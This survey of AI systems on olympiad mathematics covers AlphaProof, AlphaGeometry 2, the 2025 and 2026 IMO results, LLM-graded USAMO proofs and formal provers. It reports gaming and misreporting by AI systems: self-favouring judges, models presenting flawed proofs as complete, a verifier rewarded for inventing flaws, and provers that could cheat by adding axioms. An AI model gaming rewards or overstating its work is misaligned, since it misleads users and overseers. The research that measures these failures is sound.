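The language model learned from about 300 million computer-generated theorems. A program drew random diagrams, the engine deduced everything it could from each, and a second procedure traced every fact back to the points and steps its proof needed. This produced many examples of proofs that use an extra point. To solve a new problem, AlphaGeometry 2 runs several searches in parallel and lets them share the facts they prove. Without this search, the system solved 2 of 26 problems that need extra points when it tried only the model's top suggestion, and 9 when it tried 32 varied suggestions. The engine was more than 300 times faster than its predecessor, cutting the average time on one set of problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds.

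Chervonyi and colleagues tested the system on all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they formalized as 50 problems. The engine alone solved 16 and the full system solved 42, compared with 40.9 for an average gold medallist. Six of the eight unsolved problems involve inequalities or a variable number of points, which the geometry language cannot express. The other two require techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacks. The full system also solved 20 of 30 hard problems that had been shortlisted for the IMO but never used.

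Problem 4 of the 2024 contest shows how the two parts work together. It asks for a proof that two angles in a figure built around a triangle ABC add up to 180°. One angle has its corner at I, the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle, and its sides pass through the midpoints of two of the triangle's sides. Midpoints and the point I are awkward to relate, and Chervonyi and colleagues say that a contestant would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI so that AEB is a right angle. The midpoint of AB is then equally far from A, B and E, and this produces similar triangles that link the two angles. The engine completed the proof by comparing angles and ratios.

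Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts found "superhuman creativity" in many of the system's solutions. Two other results make a simpler explanation more plausible, which is that a fast program may find the points used in these solutions by trying many of them.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, used a decades-old technique that turns geometry into algebra. Their system had no language model and solved 21 of a set of 30 problems, four fewer than the first AlphaGeometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, a 2025 paper on a system called HAGeo, reports that adding points to the diagrams at random was enough to solve 25 of the 30, the same number as the first AlphaGeometry. Choosing the points by simple rules solved 28, and also solved the 2024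 Olympiad's geometry problem within 20 seconds. AlphaGeometry 2 solves all 30, so its language model may account for only the last few problems on this set.

### The contest run

The IMO's organisers provided the problems, and people at Google DeepMind translated them by hand into Lean or the geometry language. Two mathematicians marked the solutions under the IMO's rules: Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems.

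| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Neither system | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Neither system | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |

Only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year. Gold started at 29 points, and 58 contestants reached it.

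Google DeepMind said that one problem took minutes and the others up to three days, but it did not give separate times for the three problems AlphaProof solved. The fastest was apparently Problem 4, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved 19 seconds after receiving the translated version. Chervonyi and colleagues give the time as "within 30 seconds".

### Problem 1 from prose to proof

*IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024) lists Santiago Rodriguez of Colombia as the proposer of Problem 1. The problem is to find all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is divisible by n, where ⌊x⌋ is the greatest integer not above x. For example, α = 2 works because the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is divisible by n. But α = 1 fails because the sum for n = 2 is 3, which is not divisible by 2.

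The Lean version has to state that two sets are equal, but AlphaProof did not receive the second set. Van Doorn guessed the rough form of AlphaProof's input, and Wieser confirmed his guess. The following statement is equivalent.

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ j ∈ Finset.range n, ⌊(j + 1) * α⌋}
    = _ := by
  sorry
```

The part in braces is the set of real numbers α for which every positive n divides the sum in the problem. `Finset.range n` runs from 0 to n − 1, so j + 1 runs from 1 to n. The underscore stands for the missing answer and `sorry` for the missing proof.

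AlphaProof needed a candidate for the underscore before it could prove anything. By Rute's account of the talk, Gemini proposed candidates and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Another participant in the discussion cited Gowers as saying that the system generated many candidates and eliminated many of them with easy counterexamples. "All integers", for instance, fails at α = 1. The candidate that survived was

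```lean
{α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}
```

which is the set of even integers.

Lean alone cannot check whether a proposed answer is a real answer. In a second discussion, *The set of all even numbers*, opened by AaronHu (2024), the Lean developer Mario Carneiro asked what would stop a system from copying the set on the left-hand side of the equation into the blank and proving that it equals itself. Wieser asked in reply what stops a human contestant from doing the same. A marker would give such an answer no credit, but would have to look at it first. Myers cited the problem as one that software could not easily mark by itself, since the answer can reasonably be written in several ways.

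Once the candidate answer is filled in, the theorem is an equality between two sets, and a proof has to show that each contains the other. One direction is short, because if α = 2k, the sum is 2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1), which is a multiple of n.

The other direction must rule out every other real number. Subtracting an even integer from α changes the sum by a multiple of n, so it is enough to consider −1 < α ≤ 1. The case α = 1 is already ruled out. If 0 < α < 1, let m be the first integer for which mα ≥ 1. The terms before the m-th are all 0 and the m-th is 1, so the sum for n = m is 1, which is not divisible by m because m ≥ 2. If −1 < α < 0, let m be the first integer for which mα < −1. The first m − 1 terms are each −1 and the m-th is −2, so the sum is −(m + 1), which is again not divisible by m. This leaves only α = 0, so the original number must be an even integer.

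This proof was written for human readers and is not a translation of AlphaProof's. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q1*, a Lean proof written by people, uses a similar argument, confining α to smaller and smaller intervals until no number is left. In AlphaProof's search, a tactic that split the equation into its two directions would create one of the special nodes described above. AlphaProof would soon prove the easy direction, and the node's value would then depend on the hard one.

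### What six problems can show

The problems were new, so AlphaProof could not have seen their solutions in training. The proofs are public, and Lean checked three of them. The contest therefore shows that in 2024 a machine could find complete proofs of some very hard school problems, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the machine would succeed.

By a rough estimate from the test-set results, the system's most likely score was 28, with a probability of about 40%. It had a 16% chance of scoring 35 or more, which would have won gold, and a 44% chance of scoring 21 or less, below the silver cutoff of 22. The estimate assumes that AlphaProof's chance of solving each 2024 problem was its success rate in that subject at 500 TPU-days, that the outcomes were independent, and that AlphaGeometry 2 was certain to solve its problem. The true chances could differ, since the 2024 problems may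 have been easier or harder than past ones. But with only six problems, the same system could plausibly have won bronze or gold.

The estimate also suggests that the two failures in combinatorics were not bad luck, since even with the largest budget the system solves only a fifth of past problems in that subject. Part of the difficulty may be that arguments about arrangements and strategies can become very long in Lean. Myers later wrote Lean solutions to Problems 3 and 5. His solution to Problem 5 was longer than any IMO solution then in the two main Lean collections, and his solution to Problem 3 was longer still.

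The system was one point short of gold, but in practice it would have had to solve a fifth problem to gain that point. AlphaProof produces either a complete proof or none, so it could not earn points for partial progress as contestants can.

### Days of computing and translation by hand

Within minutes of the announcement, Kevin Buzzard questioned whether anyone could claim a silver medal after taking three days over a problem. Three days is 16 times the length of an IMO session, and he had no doubt that the students would have solved far more with that much time.

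The objection succeeds against the claim that the system performed like a silver medallist, because a medal measures what someone can do in nine hours. It has less force against the claim that the system can find the proofs. Elapsed time is also a poor measure for a machine, since adding chips can shorten it. The amount of computing used per problem would be a better measure. It also matters for the compression argument, because a proof that requires many chips running for days will not soon become routine.

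Translation by hand gives less of an advantage on a problem like the first, where the Lean version follows the prose closely and leaves the answer blank. Buzzard said he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if the team had supplied the answers. For other problems, translation is part of the challenge. Myers warned that Problem 5 would be easy to misstate, though AlphaProof gained nothing from having it translated. In geometry, Chervonyi and colleagues found that Gemini could correctly translate 33 of 44 past problems, so people still had to translate the other 11. Google DeepMind also tried an experimental system that worked directly in prose on the 2024 problems, and the following year prose systems reached gold without translation.

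The machine did not work under the same conditions as the students, so "silver-medal level" is best read as describing its score. Hubert and colleagues mention the days of computing in their abstract. According to Nature Asia, they also acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, which they leave to future research.

Opinions differed on what the result meant for mathematicians. Buzzard thought research was out of reach, because every IMO problem can be solved with a small, well-defined list of techniques, and Lean could not yet even state the interesting conjectures in his own field. Morrison thought AlphaProof was much closer to being useful, because mathematicians often wonder whether some smaller statement is true before building on it, and a "yes" from a machine would help them even if nobody could read the proof. Luigi Massacci, another participant, pointed out that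 Google can do far more computing in an hour than a mathematician with a laptop, who might not get an answer within their career.

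## Written proofs at gold-medal level in the 2025 Olympiad

A language model that writes proofs in prose has no automatic checker like Lean, which AlphaProof used to verify its proofs. In the spring of 2025, even the best publicly available models failed on most problems of that year's USA Olympiad. In July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six IMO problems.

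### Released models on the 2025 USA Olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) follows the IMO's format. For *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the 2025 problems within hours of their publication. They asked for a thorough proof and warned in the prompt that stating the result would not be enough. Each model tried every problem four times.

The four judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Each judge took three problems, so two judges marked every solution independently. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the team wrote one from solutions posted on the Art of Problem Solving forum, after the judges had checked those solutions. Problem 1, for example, concerns the digits of n^k in base 2n. A solution earned one point for a formula for the digits, three for rewriting the formula so that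 it was easy to bound, two for the bound and one for finishing the argument.

Each of the six models in the first round averaged 2.0 points or fewer out of 42, less than 5%. They included OpenAI's o1-pro and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's original R1. Petrov and colleagues later added five more models, without fully hiding their names from the judges. Four of these did better, but most of their points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

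The team also tried language models as judges, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows average totals out of 42.

| Model | Human judges | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
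| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

As a judge, o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as human judges did. Its successor o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured OpenAI's models. It gave o1-pro 12.8 points and Alibaba's QwQ 7.1, although the human judges scored them equally. Inaccurate judges are a problem for training as well as testing, because a model rewarded by o3-mini would learn to write whatever o3-mini scored highly.

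Most of the errors were logical, such as steps that did not follow or crucial claims labeled trivial, and few were arithmetic. On Problem 3, a game between Alice and Bob, most models produced arguments that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy. On Problem 4, a geometry problem, 9 of the 44 attempts were correct, and all nine used long algebraic calculations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it often cited theorems that the judges could not find.

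Some errors came from the models' training. Problem 5 of the USAMO was to find all positive integers k for which the sum of the k-th powers of the binomial coefficients C(n,0), …, C(n,n) is divisible by n + 1 for every positive integer n. With n = 2 the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, so the sum is 2^k + 2, which is divisible by 3 only if k is even. A few more examples suggest that every even k works, which is correct. A model scored only on its final answer could stop there, but on the USAMO almost all the points are for proving that every even k works for every n. None of the eleven models averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven. One of QwQ's attempts correctly reached "all even numbers" and then gave 2 as its final answer, apparently because it had been trained to end with a single value in a box.

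Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as complete. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at Problem 2. Anyone using these proofs would have had to check every one.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". Events soon supported a different view from the same spring, described in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, that o3-mini and similar models already had much of what these problems required and needed only minor improvements.

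### Two scores of 35

On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced on X his company's result with an experimental, unreleased reasoning model. According to his description, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the model read the official problem statements and wrote prose proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind followed on 21 July with an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) say in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that this version worked from the official statements and finished within the contest's time limit, unlike AlphaProof the year before.

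Each model solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6, for a total of 35 points. That was exactly the cutoff for gold, so the choice of judges mattered, because a judge who deducted one point for a small gap in any proof would have lowered the result from gold to silver.

Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered. IMO coordinators marked its solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and called the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its model's proofs. They were well qualified, but OpenAI had chosen them, and unlike the coordinators, they had not spent the week applying the official marking scheme to hundreds of students' scripts. Both companies published their proofs, so mathematicians could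 check them independently.

In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader at the contest called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few individual coordinators is not the same as submitting work through channels approved by everyone who led the marking. The post names no company. Dolinar's statement supports Google's score more strongly than the post suggests, but it covers only the answers. Google said in its announcement that the IMO's review did not cover its system, process or underlying model. The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter, quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO also could not establish whether the results were reproducible.

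OpenAI's timing caused more anger than its choice of judges. According to the grader's post, the first company announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals at the closing ceremony, and rival companies then rushed to publish. At the dinner afterward, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the IMO Board had asked all AI labs to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Willison also quotes a reply from OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said OpenAI had consulted an IMO board member before publishing and had waited until after the award ceremony, as the member asked. The two companies may have received different requests, since OpenAI had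 not entered.

Terence Tao, who attended the contest, warned in remarks quoted by The Sizzle that the teams chose their own test conditions, so people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between a model and the students. If a model had an even chance of solving each of the five problems in one attempt, a single attempt at each would solve all five only 3% of the time. If its developers ran eight attempts at each problem in parallel and could always pick out a correct one, the chance would rise to 98%. Both versions would finish within four and a half hours, and a reader who saw only the submitted proofs could not tell them apart.

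### What the companies disclosed

Luong and Lockhart describe a technique they call parallel thinking, in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Google also trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques on data about multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. The model had access to a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and its instructions included general hints on how to approach IMO problems. The students had no reference material during the exam, although they had spent years studying similar collections.

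OpenAI disclosed even less. Wei presented the result as an advance in how long a model can reason and in reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing proofs several pages long. He measured reasoning time by how long the best human solvers take, which was about 10 minutes for a problem in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem.

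Neither company said how many lines of reasoning it ran on each problem, how much computing power they used or how the system chose which proof to submit. Neither explained how it scored prose proofs during training. The marks o3-mini gave the USAMO solutions show that such scoring is difficult. Two open papers describe ways to reach a similar result.

### A generator trained against a proof checker

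*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes the method behind a DeepSeek model that writes prose proofs. The main idea is to train a model to find flaws in proofs, then use its judgments as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

The researchers began with 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving site and had an existing model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the verifier, to write a review of each proof and score it. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the mathematicians' score, so a verifier that gave 0.5 to a fundamentally flawed proof received a reward of 0.5.

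Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score the reviews as well, and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws in a review were real and justified the score. After they added this judgment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of its reviews, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores it gave proofs remained as accurate.

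The next model to train was the generator, which writes the proofs. At first it had the weakness that Petrov and colleagues had found. When it had to write a proof and review it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily see the flaws. Shao and colleagues responded by rewarding honest self-review. Provided that the output has the right format,

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

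Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the generator's review. The table shows the highest possible reward in several cases, with m = 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
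| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that cannot solve a problem does best to report that it failed, but one that can find and fix its own mistakes before answering does even better.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues labelled these automatically. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every review that reported a flaw. If enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no review found a genuine flaw, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases went to mathematicians or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

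For the hardest problems, the finished model used a great deal of test-time compute. It wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, selected eight reviews of each, and wrote one revision for each pairing of a proof with a review, for a total of 512 revisions per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 of its reviews or after 16 rounds, which could produce more than 8,000 revisions for one problem.

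Mathematicians then marked the best proofs. On the 2025 IMO the model solved Problems 1 to 5, for the same 35 points as the two July entries. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human contestant. These results are weaker evidence of ability on unseen problems than the July results, since the IMO problems and their solutions had been public for four months. The model also had no time limit. Unlike the two companies, Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem, its reviews usually identified the real faults in its proof, and that its correct solutions had passed all 64 reviews.

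DeepSeek's model learned without Lean or an answer key, which supports the commenter who disagreed with Hilton and guessed that AI judges had trained the gold-medal systems. But the model still needed mathematicians' scores at the start, and Shao and colleagues could confirm that the automatic labels were sound only because experts can mark problems at this level. Hilton's worry is about problems that experts cannot mark. He also expected a judge to learn to satisfy its reward without judging properly, as the verifier did when it reported flaws that did not exist.

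### Public models in a checking loop

The models publicly available in July 2025 did poorly on the same six problems. MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new contests, had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best, which people then graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% (about 13 points) and Grok 4 scored 21.4% (about 9). GPT-5, released in August, later scored 38.1% (about 16). All three scores were below the bronze cutoff of 19 points. Scientific American reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other models produced no fully correct solutions in the July test, while Epoch AI credits Gemini with solving one problem, counting the best of four results.

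In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) got much better results from the same three models without further training. They wrote one prompt telling the model to solve a problem and another telling it to grade the solution strictly, then ran the two in a loop.

1. The solver writes a solution, with instructions to report partial results instead of guessing if it cannot finish.
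2. The model reviews its own work and tries to improve it.
3. The marker goes through the solution line by line and writes a report. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, separately from gaps in the justification. An example of a critical error in the prompt is to conclude from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D.
4. The model may go over the report and delete complaints that are mistaken.
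5. The solver corrects the solution, which returns to the marker.

The loop accepts a solution only after it passes the marker five times, and stops if serious errors keep appearing. Huang and Yang report that the loop solved Problems 1 to 5 correctly with each of the three models.

The second step helps because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per reply, and in Huang and Yang's runs it almost always used them all on its first attempt at an IMO problem. Each further step gave it up to 32,768 more. MathArena's 32 solutions also took a lot of computation, but each had to fit within the limit for a single reply, and selecting the best one could not finish an incomplete proof.

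Repeated marking reduces the risk of accepting a flawed proof. If the marker overlooked a flaw 30% of the time and its five checks were independent, all five would miss it about once in 400 cases. The real risk is probably greater, because the same model does all the marking and may miss the same flaw every time. Huang and Yang found that their marker seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often.

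Huang and Yang ran the loop "some number of times" on each problem, so the number of attempts behind their IMO result is uncertain, as it is for the companies' results. MathArena provided stronger evidence by testing the loop on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone, which would have ranked 92nd among 434 contestants, and 94.5% in the loop, which would have ranked third.

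Much of the gap between the public models and the July entries therefore came from how people used the models. Epoch AI reached a similar view from different evidence. It notes that in May Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated harder, on a scale of Olympiad difficulty, than the IMO problem Gemini 2.5 Pro solved. It sees Deep Think's IMO score as realising potential that earlier models already had. The companies' special training probably still mattered, since Deep Think and OpenAI's model reached 35 points within the contest's time limit, whereas Huang and Yang had no time limit.

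### Problem 6

All of these systems failed to solve the same problem, as did Aristotle and Seed-Prover, two systems that attempted the contest in Lean. The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid of unit squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles can be any size, but their sides must lie on grid lines and they cannot overlap.

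The obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal uncovered. On a 4 × 4 grid it looks like this, with a letter for each tile and a dot for each uncovered square.

```text
. A A A
D . B B
D E . C
D E F .
```

This takes 6 tiles, and on an n × n grid it takes 2n − 2. That is the minimum for grids of side 1, 2 and 3, which need 0, 2 and 4 tiles. A solver who works out these cases by hand may conclude that the answer for 2025 is 4,048. But on a 4 × 4 grid, a pinwheel around a central square needs only 5 tiles.

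```text
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The number of tiles saved grows with the grid. A 9 × 9 grid needs 12 tiles instead of 16. For the 2025 × 2025 grid, where 2025 = 45², the best arrangement has 44 × 44 = 1,936 square tiles of side 45, slightly offset like bricks, and 176 smaller pieces around the edge. The total is 2,112, a little over half the obvious guess.

A complete solution must also prove that no arrangement can use fewer than 2,112 tiles, whichever squares it leaves uncovered. One proof starts by listing the column of each uncovered square, row by row, which gives the numbers 1 to 2025 in some order. By a theorem of Paul Erdős and George Szekeres, any such list contains a rising sequence of length a and a falling sequence of length b, not necessarily of neighbouring entries, with a × b at least 2025, so a + b is at least 90. The proof then shows that the tiling needs at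 least 2025 + a + b − 3 tiles, which is 2,112 or more. The diagonal arrangement also fits this formula, with a = 2025 and b = 1.

Nothing in Problem 6 suggests rising and falling sequences, and it is easy to overlook that 2025 is a square number because it was also the year of the contest. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on the problem and only six solved it.

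The methods that worked on the other five problems also fail on this one. Running many attempts in parallel helps only if some of them contain the right idea. A loop that checks and repairs proofs can fill a gap, but if the solver has settled on the wrong answer, 4,048, every repaired proof still argues for a false claim, and a good marker will reject it. Petrov and colleagues had already found that models tend to treat patterns from small cases as general and to repeat the same wrong strategy across attempts.

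### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai in July. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu, claimed scores of 42 out of 42 for their respective systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 contestants matched that score. After the students had sat the exam, the companies received the problems and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading.

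If this account is right, these entries addressed some of the objections raised in 2025, because the companies no longer chose their own judges or time limits. But the account comes from the companies, and The Straits Times quotes no IMO official on either of the 2026 scores, whereas Dolinar confirmed Google's score in 2025. As with the 2025 entries, it is unclear how many attempts the systems made or how much computing power they used.

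Four more perfect scores come from a test that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Many news reports treated all six scores as equivalent. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude marked the solutions in Das's test, including those from Anthropic's model. Models of 2026 are much better markers than o4-mini was, but o4-mini's bias toward OpenAI's solutions is a reason to have people mark the solutions before accepting a perfect score.

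High scores had also become cheap. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs marked blind. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download, scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. Its run cost 12 cents, while the run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much. In the 2025 USAMO test, DeepSeek's updated R1 had earned 12.6 points, at a cost of about 23 cents for one pass through the six problems. The contests and judges differed, and Cline has an interest in showing that its product works well with cheap models. Even so, AlphaProof had needed up to three days of computing for a single problem only two years earlier.

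## Formal theorem provers on fixed problem sets

The IMO sets only six new problems a year, and people have to mark the prose solutions. A formal prover writes its proofs in Lean or a similar language, so they need no human marker. Researchers can therefore test it on hundreds of old problems and compare it with other provers on the same set. Most published scores come from two sets, miniF2F and PutnamBench. Provers had solved nearly all of miniF2F by July 2025, and one completed PutnamBench in August 2026.

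### miniF2F and PutnamBench

miniF2F contains 488 school-level problems in two equal halves. Developers may use one half in training and report their scores on the other, the test set of 244 problems. More than half of the test problems come from MATH, a collection of school exercises, and 20 come from IMOs held between 1959 and 2019. Yousefzadeh and colleagues note that some have one-line Lean proofs while others may need more than a thousand lines.

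*PutnamBench* is a harder set of problems from the Putnam contest, which Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) translated into Lean by hand. The Lean version now has 672 problems. Students at the Putnam get twelve problems in two three-hour sessions, and the median score is typically 0 out of 120. The problems draw on university subjects such as analysis and abstract algebra, so a prover has to use more of Mathlib.

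When PutnamBench launched, the methods that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried proved fewer than 1% of its problems in total. GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, solved only one Lean problem with ten attempts at each. The problem, one of the easiest ever set in the Putnam, was to show that every product ab of two integers greater than 1 equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. GPT-4o chose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and Lean's automatic tactics confirmed the algebra.

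In these tests, a prover receives a Lean statement with the proof missing. It solves the problem if Lean accepts at least one of its attempts, and there is no partial credit. Evaluators also have to rule out tricks such as adding the conclusion as an axiom or changing a definition. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen*, a test of coding agents on PutnamBench, forbids both and checks the results with a separate program, SafeVerify. Another such program, Comparator, which Lean's website lists among the launches of June 2026, independently re-checks each proof in an isolated environment.

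### One step at a time or the whole proof at once

A step-level prover, such as AlphaProof, searches for a proof one tactic at a time and can drop a bad idea as soon as Lean rejects it. This requires an enormous number of small decisions. BFS-Prover, a step-level system from February 2025, was allowed 2,048 × 2 × 600 search steps per problem, or about 2.5 million. *Seed-Prover* (2025), a paper on a prover from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, argues that such fine-grained interaction often leaves no room for high-level reasoning.

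A whole-proof prover writes a complete Lean proof in each attempt, and its budget is the number of attempts allowed. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reports results for one such model at successive stages of training. The base model solved nearly a third of the miniF2F test problems. Fine-tuning raised its score by about two thirds, and reinforcement learning raised it again at every attempt budget. DeepSeek had earlier found that, in mathematics written in prose, reinforcement learning mostly helped a model choose correct answers it was already likely to produce. With Lean checking the proofs, the model seems to have learned to prove theorems it could not prove before.

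The next improvement was to let the model reason at length in prose before writing Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on PutnamBench. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the largest model solved 16 problems when it wrote Lean directly and 49 when it reasoned first. The reasoning made its output on miniF2F about nine times longer.

When a prover writes a whole proof at once, one bad line near the end makes the proof fail, but Lean still shows which tactics passed and where the first error occurred. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used this information in training by scoring the tactics before the first error differently from those after it. The gains were small. One model's miniF2F score rose from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts.

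Using Lean's error messages while solving a problem helps much more. Seed-Prover writes a proof, then revises it using the error messages and its own summary of the attempt, with a limit of 8 to 16 revisions. These range from correcting the Lean syntax to changing the whole argument. With revisions, it proved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO using the equivalent of 64 to 256 whole proofs, compared with 8,192 without them.

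### Planning in prose and proving lemmas

Long proofs need a plan. For example, to prove that 6 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2) for every natural number n, one could show separately that 2 and 3 divide the product. In Lean, the plan looks like this.

```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
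  omega
```

Each `have` line states a lemma that still needs a proof. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, derives the theorem from the two lemmas. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved either one, and a prover can then try to prove them one at a time.

DeepSeek used such skeletons to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Its general model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote a proof in prose and then the skeleton, and a much smaller prover filled the gaps. Ren and colleagues selected problems that the small prover could not solve as a whole but whose gaps it had filled completely. They used the resulting several hundred examples, each pairing a prose plan with a finished Lean proof, to train one large model to do both jobs. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Early in that stage, its proofs often did not follow its plan, so they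 also penalised proofs that left out the planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

Seed-Prover can also collect lemmas before it has a plan. In its heavy setting, which uses the most compute, it generates about 5,000 conjectures about a problem, for instance that an unknown function is injective or periodic. It tries to prove or disprove each one, and after days of work it has several thousand proved facts. It then selects a few hundred of the most promising and uses them to try to solve the original problem. ByteDance found that facts Seed-Prover had proved in only a small share of its attempts were often crucial to the final proof.

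### How Aristotle solved five IMO problems

Aristotle, a prover from the AI company Harmonic, combines a lemma-based reasoning system that plans in prose, a step-by-step search in Lean, and a geometry solver (Harmonic, 2025, *Aristotle*).

The reasoning system starts with a theorem in Lean and writes a prose proof of it. It rewrites the proof as a series of lemmas, each needing only a very short argument, then translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects any errors Lean reports. The search then tries to prove the lemmas first and the theorem after them. If the theorem remains unproved, the system gets its list back with each lemma marked proved or unproved, keeps the proved ones and writes new ones. Its instructions list a wrong strategy and overly large steps as possible causes of failure.

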